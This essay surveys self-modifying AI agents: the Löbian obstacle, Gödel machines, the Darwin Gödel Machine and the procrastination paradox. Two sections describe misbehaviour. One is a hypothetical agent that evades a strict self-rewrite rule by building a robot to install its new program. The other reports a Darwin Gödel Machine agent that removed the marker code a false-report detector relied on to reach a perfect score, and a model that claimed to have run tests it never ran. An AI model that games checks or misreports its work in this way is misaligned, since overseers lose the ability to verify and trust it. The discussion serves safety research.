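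Steinhardt confirmed that he expected that some form of reasoning, closer to human reasoning than to formal proof, would avoid the obstacle posed by Löb's theorem and still be safe enough. Fallenstein thought this possible but not very likely. Steinhardt also complained that MIRI had offered no concrete example of the obstacle. Fallenstein could describe simplified models that run into it, but couldn't yet describe any realistic AI of general ability, and so couldn't offer a realistic self-rewriting AI as an example.

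### Two rules instead of one

Keeping the checker fixed doesn't avoid the obstacle by itself. If the checker requires a proof in T that the valves will never be open together after a change, the proof has to cover every later change that the checker will approve. Such a proof again needs the step from "provable" to "true", so the checker could reject even the faster sorting method.

The checker must therefore ask for less. One way is to split the action criterion, with one rule for the outside world and another for the agent's own program:

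- If b acts on the outside world, the agent may perform b only if T proves Safe(b).
- If b rewrites the agent's program, the agent may perform b only if T proves that the new program obeys both of these rules.

A1 can now rewrite itself as A0. It only has to prove that A0 follows the two rules, which it can do by examining A0's program. It never has to infer that what A0 proves is true. The designers make that inference instead. They believe T is sound, so they can conclude that every outside action in the series will be safe.

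Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's naturalistic principle excludes such special rules, because an agent can change itself by acting on the outside world. The danger is greatest if one rule is looser than the other. Suppose the designers relax the first rule to allow any outside action that is 99% likely to be safe, because a real agent can prove very little about its physical surroundings. They keep the second rule, on self-rewrites, strict because a bad rewrite could ruin everything. If the agent wants to install a new program but can't prove that the program obeys the rules, it can still get it installed through an outside action that the first rule allows.

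1. The agent designs a small robot that will open the agent's case and write the new program into its memory.
2. Building the robot leaves the agent's program unchanged, so it counts as an outside action, and only the first rule applies.
3. The agent is 99% sure that the result will be safe, so it builds the robot.
4. The robot, which neither rule binds, installs the new program.

The agent might build the robot without trying to evade its designers. If the new program would serve the agent's goal better, building the robot may be the best action that the first rule allows. If each rewrite has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, the chance that 100 rewrites are all safe is about 37%.

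The gap exists even with the original first rule. T can prove that a program that only holds both valves shut is safe, so the agent may build a robot that installs it. But this program never looks for a proof before it acts, so the second rule would have forbidden the agent from installing it directly.

The designers could extend the second rule to any action that eventually alters the agent's program, but the agent would then have to work out which actions do so. Asking an engineer for advice might be one of them. The split criterion also doesn't help A1 build A0 as a separate machine. Building A0 is an outside action, so A1 must prove the action is safe and faces the original obstacle again.

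### A fixed upper level

A commenter on one of Demski's project proposals suggested keeping the upper level of a learning algorithm fixed while letting what it learns become very powerful. The commenter put current deep learning in this category. They thought such a system might be easier to reason about than one that can rewrite itself completely, since full self-improvement seemed to add much more difficulty.

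Demski answered that he had lost interest in the Löbian approach himself, because probabilistic results might be strong enough and have solutions that look less suspicious. He would rather prove safety properties of a whole system than a safety condition for every action. But he did not think a fixed upper level solved the problem. Without knowing what algorithm the learning process has produced, nobody can rule out that the algorithm contains something like an agent with its own views about self-improvement. Knowing what the process would eventually converge to doesn't help, because convergence takes too long. The commenter replied that good enough guarantees about the system would also show that any such inner agent was too limited to improve itself.

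The project proposal gives another reason to care whether a system would remove its own constraints if it had the chance. If it would, its designers are effectively its opponents and have to make sure it never gets that chance. In the robot example, they would have to anticipate every device the agent might build.

### The Gödel machine

The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber took the opposite approach. His paper *Gödel Machines* describes a problem solver that may rewrite any part of its own code once it has proved that the rewrite is useful.

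The machine starts with axioms that describe its hardware, its own program, what its designers know about the environment, and its goal, expressed as a utility function. Its program includes a proof searcher, which looks for a new program and a proof that switching to it will increase utility. When the searcher finds both, the machine switches. *2006* (2007), a survey of the history of AI, points out that a rewrite may even destroy the proof searcher.

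Schmidhuber proves that each rewrite is globally optimal. This holds because the machine switches to a rewrite only after proving that switching now is worth more than continuing to search. Suppose the present program is worth 100 if it never changes, and a rewrite worth 110 is available. If continuing to search is worth 120, because the search will probably find a better rewrite, the machine doesn't switch.

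Comparing two programs avoids the obstacle in some cases. Suppose a new program performs one task better tomorrow, then makes the same rewrites at the same times as the old program would have. Whether those later rewrites are good or bad, their effects are the same for both programs, so the machine can prove that the new program is better without proving that the later rewrites are useful.

A change to the proof searcher is harder to justify. The new searcher may find different proofs and so make different rewrites, and the machine has to show that these won't make matters worse. Löb's theorem blocks the general argument that the rewrites will be useful because the new searcher must first prove them useful, just as it stopped A1 from trusting A0's proofs. The machine might still find a different proof in favour of a particular new searcher.

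Schmidhuber (2005) acknowledges that the Gödel machine's optimality is relative to Gödel's limits on provability, but says these limits "should not worry us", because humans can't do much either when there is no proof that a rewrite is useful. This answer doesn't cover the Löbian obstacle. Designers who trust the axiom system T may have an excellent reason to accept a new proof searcher, which is that it uses the same axioms and checks its proofs correctly. The machine can establish both facts and still be unable to conclude that it should accept the searcher.

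In *Problems of self reference in self improving space time embedded intelligence*, Fallenstein and Soares (2014) study agents, much like Gödel machines, that change themselves only if they can prove that the change is, in a certain sense, safe. These agents face the Löbian obstacle, but under certain assumptions about the outside world they can still justify minor changes that leave most of their design intact.

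### A small kernel and a narrower question

Amin keeps a small checker fixed and, like Schmidhuber, compares the new program with the old one. The proof only has to show that the new rules preserve what the old ones did, not that the change is useful.

Programming languages that let a program change its own interpreter have existed since the early 1980s, but people found them very hard to reason about. Mitchell Wand showed that in one such setting, two pieces of code are interchangeable only if they are identical except for variable names. Even an obviously harmless simplification could then affect a program that inspects the code. Amin thinks such languages were hard to reason about only because nobody could check the changes to the interpreter. Proof checkers have since become practical for large programs, and language models can propose changes together with the proofs.

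Amin distinguishes between a policy, which each change must satisfy, and a guarantee, which holds after any number of changes. If each of a thousand changes preserves what the rules did before it, the final rules still do everything the original ones did. Nobody has to trust the proofs that later versions propose, because Lean's fixed kernel checks each one when it arrives. By contrast, the HOL4 work aimed to let a system accept a new version based on a proof that it was safe.

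Amin's design doesn't require users to trust the proposer, but they must trust the kernel and decide whether the policy covers what they care about. The proofs don't show that new behaviour is desirable. The change that made (2 3 4) give 24 passed the gate, but a change that made it give 9 could preserve the old behaviour just as well.

The gate in this design could also accept weaker evidence than a proof, such as a record of how a change behaved in a sandbox, an isolated environment where a program can't damage anything outside it.

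### Tests in place of proofs

In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replace the Gödel machine's proofs with tests. They consider it impossible in practice to prove that most changes to an AI system are beneficial. For example, an extra tool for running tests may help a coding agent in one setting and confuse it in another, depending on how its language model was trained.

The system begins with a single coding agent, which consists of Python code around a language model. The agent can change the code but not the model. At first it has two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files. The system then repeats the following steps.

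1. It picks a parent from an archive of agents. Agents with high scores and few children have a better chance, but every agent has some chance.
2. The parent examines the logs of its own test results, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code.
3. The system tests the new agent on programming tasks.
4. It adds the new agent to the archive if the agent runs and can still edit code, even if its score is lower than its parent's.

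Zhang and colleagues ran 80 rounds on each of two sets of tasks. The best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on the tasks they used from SWE-bench Verified, which consists of problems from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full set of Polyglot tasks, which cover several programming languages. The results are from 2025 and used models that are no longer current. One run on SWE-bench took about two weeks.

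The improvement carried over to other tasks and a different model. The best agent from the SWE-bench run scored 28.9% on Polyglot, which it had never seen, compared with 14.2% for the initial agent. With a newer language model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, it solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks, while the initial agent solved 19.0%.

The archive was also important. Two ancestors of the best SWE-bench agent scored lower than their parents, but a later descendant surpassed every earlier agent. A system that kept only immediate improvements would have abandoned that line. The archive also partly addresses Fallenstein's worry about long series of changes, because the system can return to an earlier agent after a bad change.

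That works only for damage that the tests reveal and the archive can reverse. The system also used fairly few tasks to test each agent. It tried each one on 10 tasks, gave those that passed another 50, and on SWE-bench tested only the most promising on 200. An agent that can solve 40% of all such tasks will typically score between about 28% and 52% on 60 random ones. Such tests can help identify better programmers, but they can't establish that a risk is very low. Showing with 95% confidence that a kind of change goes wrong less than once in a hundred billion times would take about 300 billion trials without a failure.

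Zhang and colleagues also assume that an agent that programs better will be better at improving itself, since self-improvement is a programming task. But the tests don't measure safety, and Zhang and colleagues warn that repeated changes could amplify faults the tests overlook. They ran the agents in sandboxes with time limits, recorded every change, and found no evidence of harmful behaviour.

### An agent that removed the evidence

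In another experiment, Zhang and colleagues used their system to look for agents that didn't falsely report running tests. When the language model had a very long text to work with, it sometimes wrote that it had run a program's tests and they had all passed, although it had run nothing. One agent got a perfect score without solving this problem.

To detect the false reports, they had the agent's code attach special markers to the record of each real tool use. If the markers appeared in the model's own writing, the model was imitating a tool instead of using one. An agent could score up to 1 for avoiding such imitations and, if it had none, up to 1 more for using tools.

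Over 150 rounds, one agent reached a score of 1.67 honestly, after earlier agents in its line had tried methods such as deleting false reports from the model's text. Another reached the maximum of 2.0 after only two changes, by removing the code that attached the markers, despite instructions to leave the markers alone. The model could still invent results, but it had no markers to copy, so the detector found nothing.

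Zhang and colleagues hid the detector from the agents because this kind of cheating was more common when the agents could see it. But the detector relied on markers that the agents' own code produced, so an agent could defeat it without knowing how it worked. Part of the fixed checker was therefore in code that the agent could change. People discovered the cheating because they could compare the agent's score with the changes it had made.

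The 2025 system could not change how it maintained the archive or chose parents. Zhang and colleagues left this to future work, partly because of the cost. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) reports that one successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, guides its search differently, by considering an agent's clade, meaning the agent and all its descendants. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents and Gödel Agent make more of the machinery editable, including the procedure by which they modify themselves.

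Zhang and colleagues suggest exploring a component that the system cannot modify and that can evaluate and halt the rest of the system. To prevent the cheating in their own experiment, this component would have to keep its own record of tool use instead of relying on markers from the agent's code.

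## Whether trust without end leads to endless postponement

Several of the proposals aim at an endless series of agents, each of which trusts the next. Such a series can fail even if every agent has the right goal and follows its rule correctly. This is called the procrastination paradox.

In their 2014 paper, Fallenstein and Soares describe an agent that wants someone to press a button and doesn't care when. Each day it can press the button or do nothing. If it does nothing, it will be in the same situation tomorrow, with the same program. It reasons that tomorrow it will either press the button or have found an argument that someone will press it later. Either way, someone presses the button, so the agent doesn't need to press it today.

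The agent therefore does nothing. The next day it goes through the same argument and does nothing again, so nobody ever presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares compare the agent to a person who is always planning to do a piece of work later.

The argument only requires the agent to have enough trust in its successor's reasoning, with or without formal proof, so it can also be used to test proposals that rely on probabilities.

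### Where the false conclusion gets in

In the formal version, the agent's default action is to press, and it may do something else only if it finds a proof in its theory T that the alternative is at least as good. Each action b has a value v(b) between 0 and 1. Pressing has value 1, and waiting has the same value as the agent's next action.

1. If the agent waits, it will follow the same rule tomorrow.
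2. So tomorrow it will either press or perform an action b for which T proves v(b) ≥ v(press).
3. If T proves v(b) ≥ v(press), then v(b) ≥ v(press).
4. So tomorrow's action will be worth at least 1.
5. So waiting is worth at least as much as pressing, and the agent may wait.

The false conclusion comes from line 3, where the agent assumes that its own theory is sound. This is the step A1 lacked when it tried to approve A0. If T contained line 3 for every b, then by Löb's theorem T would prove that every action is at least as good as the default, and so that the default is the worst possible action.

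If T is ZFC itself, line 3 is unavailable, so the agent finds no proof and presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares conclude that the Löbian obstacle prevents the paradox in ZFC, because an agent that can't trust its successor to press the button presses it itself.

The finite hierarchy T+n also passes the test. Suppose the agent starts with T+7 and hands over to a successor one level lower each time it waits. T+7 proves that whatever T+6 proves is true, so the first agent has line 3 and may wait. Seven agents can wait, but the eighth has only T and presses the button. Each of the first seven was right that a later agent would press. The countdown was the main objection to this hierarchy, but it also ends the postponement.

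### The theorem on endless soundness

An endless series such as Herreshoff's T–n has no last agent. Yudkowsky's *The Procrastination Paradox* reports a theorem by Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong about all such series. If a computer can list a series of theories T₀, T₁, T₂ and so on, each of which contains PA and proves the soundness schema for the next, then all of the theories have only nonstandard models.

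One can prove this by giving each theory Tₙ to an agent, agent n, that can press the button. Agent n presses it on day n unless Tₙ proves that a later agent will press it. The diagonal lemma allows this circular rule. Let E(n) be the statement "some agent after agent n presses the button".

1. Reason in Tₙ. Agent n+1 either presses or doesn't.
2. If it presses, E(n) is true.
3. If it doesn't, then by its rule, Tₙ₊₁ proves E(n+1).
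4. Since Tₙ trusts Tₙ₊₁, E(n+1) is true. An agent that comes after agent n+1 also comes after agent n, so E(n) is true.
5. Tₙ has therefore proved E(n). The same argument works for every n.
6. Now consider the agents from outside. Since Tₙ proves E(n), agent n doesn't press. This is true of every agent, so nobody presses, and every E(n) is false.

Each theory therefore proves something false about the ordinary numbers. In its nonstandard models, an agent does press the button, but that agent's number is larger than every ordinary number, so the day on which it would press never arrives.

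The proof uses only part of the trust that the theorem assumes. Line 4 applies that trust only to E(n+1), which states that for some later m, no number codes a proof of E(m) in Tₘ. A theory is 2-consistent if all its theorems of this form ("for some m, for every p") are true. So for theories containing PA, the proof also explains the 2-consistency result that Łełyk and Walsh start from.

*Waterfall Truth Predicates*, a post about endless descending series like T–n, makes a related attempt using truth instead of soundness. Each level has a truth predicate for sentences that mention only later levels, limited by a condition like the one in T–n. The post tests the idea with Yablo's paradox, an endless list of sentences each equivalent to "all later sentences on this list are false". Suppose the fifth sentence is true. Then the sixth and all the sentences after it are false. But if all the sentences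 after the sixth are false, the sixth is true, which is a contradiction, so the fifth is false.

The system can prove in this way that each sentence on the list is false. But if they are all false, each of them is true, since every sentence after it is false. A reply to the post argues that a small change to the condition makes the system consistent. The system is still unsound, though, and the post concludes that it is unlikely to be very useful.

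### Trusting the next theory only to be consistent

In the series that Fallenstein found with Christiano, each theory proves only that the next is consistent, and all the theories are true of the ordinary numbers. H. Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay had already shown that a computer could list such a series, answering a question from Gaifman. Łełyk and Walsh note that the known methods of building one generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories.

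The series can't form a circle either. If T₀ proved T₁ consistent, T₁ proved T₂ consistent and T₂ proved T₀ consistent, T₀ could combine these proofs into a proof of its own consistency. So three agents can't each vouch for the next in a circle.

An agent in Fallenstein's series can rely on its successor's proof that something will never happen, but not on a proof that someone will eventually press the button. A consistent theory can prove the second claim even if it is false, because no finite calculation would refute it. The agent therefore can't complete the argument for waiting, so it presses the button.

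The agent can delegate the task if there is a deadline. Suppose the goal is that someone presses the button by day 30. If the next theory proved that someone would and nobody did, a 30-day calculation would contradict the proof. The agents may therefore wait until day 30, when that day's agent has to press the button.

Somewhat stronger trust can work even without a deadline. Łełyk and Walsh cite a computably listed series of 1-consistent theories, each of which proves that the next is 1-consistent. A theory is 1-consistent if all its theorems of the form "some number has this checkable property" are true. Suppose each agent searches for a proof only for a limited time, so a calculation can settle whether it presses. "Someone will press one day" then has this form. If an agent waits because it has proved this claim, its theory's 1-consistency guarantees that someone will eventually press.

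For every agent in this series, a proof exists that it can wait, by the same argument as before. But if every agent found its proof, nobody would press and the proofs would be wrong. So whatever computable rule the designer uses to set the time limits, some agent runs out of time before finding its proof, and it presses. Trust doesn't lead to endless postponement here because justifying it eventually takes longer than the time limits allow.

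### Deadlines of unknown length

Fallenstein's other repair, the theory Tκ, uses the symbol κ for an unspecified whole number. The goal can then be for someone to press within κ days, and an agent may wait only after proving in Tκ that someone will press within κ days of today.

Suppose κ is above 0. Tomorrow's agent will either press or have a proof that someone will press within κ days of tomorrow. Today's agent can infer from such a proof that someone will press within κ − 1 days of tomorrow, which is within κ days of today, so it could safely wait. But if κ is 0, someone has to press today. The agent can't prove that κ is above 0, so it presses.

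The controllers that used Tκ to keep two valves safe had nothing to prove when κ was 0, so they could delegate forever. For the button, κ = 0 is the hardest case, and it prevents all delegation. It also prevents some useful work, such as walking to a button a day away, because the agent could not prove that setting out would achieve the goal within κ days when κ might be 0.

A variant discussed under the LessWrong post *tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* lets the agent prove that κ is greater than any given number n. This agent can rule out κ = 0, so it no longer has that reason to press today. But κ can't be any ordinary number, so a deadline of κ days never arrives.

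### Postponement with probabilities

Fallenstein and Soares report that the probabilistic system of Christiano and his co-authors is subject to the paradox in almost the same form. Under the system's reflection principle, if a reasoner's probability for a sentence lies strictly between two bounds, the reasoner is certain that the probability does. Suppose all the agents share the same probabilities, and agent n presses unless it gives E(n) probability 1.

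1. Suppose E(n+1) has a probability below 1. Then the reasoner is certain that it does, by the reflection principle. So the reasoner is certain that agent n+1 will press, and E(n) has probability 1.
2. Suppose instead that E(n+1) has probability 1. E(n) follows from E(n+1), so it has probability 1 too.
3. So E(n) has probability 1 for every n, and nobody presses.

The agents all wait, even though each waits only if it is certain that a later agent will press. The reasoner is certain that some later agent will assign a probability slightly below 1 to any agent pressing after it, and will therefore press. But each actual agent assigns this a probability of exactly 1. The argument requires only that the reflection principle be true of the reasoner's probabilities, not that the reasoner believe the principle in general, which it can't do.

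Reflective oracles, which answer questions about how machines that consult them will behave, also allow endless postponement but don't make it inevitable. Let Bₙ be a machine that is meant to return 1 if agent n or a later agent presses the button. Checking the agents one by one might take forever, so Bₙ asks the oracle how likely it is that agent n presses or Bₙ₊₁ returns 1, and returns 1 with that probability. Agent n must press if the probability that Bₙ₊₁ returns 1 is below 1. Otherwise, it may press or not.

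Suppose Bₙ returned 1 with a probability below 1. Then Bₙ₊₁ would too, so agent n would have to press. But that would make Bₙ certain to return 1, contradicting the assumption. So every Bₙ is certain to return 1. This doesn't require anyone to press, because Bₙ can return 1 just because Bₙ₊₁ does, Bₙ₊₁ because Bₙ₊₂ does, and so on. The oracle's answers about all these machines are correct even if no one ever presses the button. With a different reflective oracle, an agent may press.

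### Making delay costly

One reply is that the paradox depends on a goal for which the agent loses nothing by delaying. Suppose the button starts a pump, and each day the pump runs is worth 10% less than the day before. Let day t be worth 0.1 × 0.9ᵗ, counting today as day 0, so that all the days together are worth 1. Pressing on day n is then worth 0.9ⁿ, which is 1 today, 0.9 tomorrow and 0.81 the day after.

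An agent now has no reason to wait, even if it fully trusts its successor. It can conclude that its successor will do at least as well as pressing the button tomorrow, but that guarantees only 0.9, while pressing it today is worth 1.

A finite calculation can now refute the claim that waiting is at least as good as pressing. A pump that starts today will have earned 1 − 0.9²², or about 0.902, by the end of day 21, while waiting can never earn more than 0.9. So no consistent theory that can do this calculation can prove that waiting is as good as pressing. This holds for the theories T–n too, despite their false theorems.

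Fallenstein and Soares use the same idea for discounted goals in general. To compare an action with the default, they add what the action has earned by some date to the most it could still earn. The action is at least as good if this total never falls below what the default has earned. Since this is a claim that something never happens, an agent in Fallenstein's series of true theories can trust its successor's proof of it. The method requires a computer to be able to calculate each day's value and the weights. Fallenstein and Soares say it lets an agent justify a successor of the same design, but they leave out the details.

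Discounting still allows useful delays. Suppose the agent can spend today on a repair that makes the pump 20% more productive. Pressing tomorrow is then worth 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08, so the agent should wait. Tomorrow's agent has no further repair to make, and waiting another day would reduce the value to 0.972, so it presses.

The discount rate can vary, as long as sufficiently late events can make only a small difference to the total. The original goal doesn't meet this condition, since pressing after a billion days is worth 1 and never pressing is worth 0.

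This solution changes the goal. Suppose someone wants a civilisation to flourish indefinitely. With a discount of 1% a year, everything after the first thousand years is worth about 0.004% of the total, so extinction at that point would be almost as good as survival. Survival doesn't need discounting, because "the civilisation never ends" is the kind of claim that agents in Fallenstein's series can already trust. But when someone wants a goal achieved eventually, however late, discounting avoids the paradox only by replacing that goal with a different one.

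### Whether the paradox matters for finite agents

Some people find the paradox hard to take seriously because it requires solving a problem with infinitely many steps, and many methods of reasoning fail on such problems. The usual reply is that a person sees immediately that someone has to press the button, even in the infinite case, so a theory that doesn't reach this conclusion doesn't describe how people reason. That is a fair criticism of the theory, but it doesn't show that a real machine would put off pressing the button forever.

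If the agents know that day 100 is the last day, the argument for waiting is valid. The agent on day 100 has no successor, so it presses. The agent on day 99 can rely on this and wait, and so can all the agents before it. They are right to trust one another, but their plan ignores accidents. If there is a 1% chance each night that the button breaks, the chance that it still works on day 100 is about 37%. An agent that accounted for this risk would press on day 1, while one that treated a 1% risk as negligible each day would keep waiting.

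The paradox matters for a finite agent if its argument for waiting doesn't use any information about the end. One can check this by removing the last day from the agent's assumptions. If the agent still concludes that it may wait, it would accept the same argument in the endless case, where the conclusion is false.

An experiment could test the same thing by running series of agents over 10, 100 and 1,000 days, with no penalty for delay, and telling only some of the final agents that they are the last. If agents press the button early however long the series is, the paradox has little practical importance. If they leave it to the last day, and fail to press it when the final agent doesn't know it is the last, the finite horizon has only hidden the problem.

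One online commenter saw a real example of the paradox in GPT-4, a language model, calling itself endlessly to perform a task. The loop shows that delegation can go on without end, but it matches the paradox only if each call passes on the task on the grounds that a later call will finish it.
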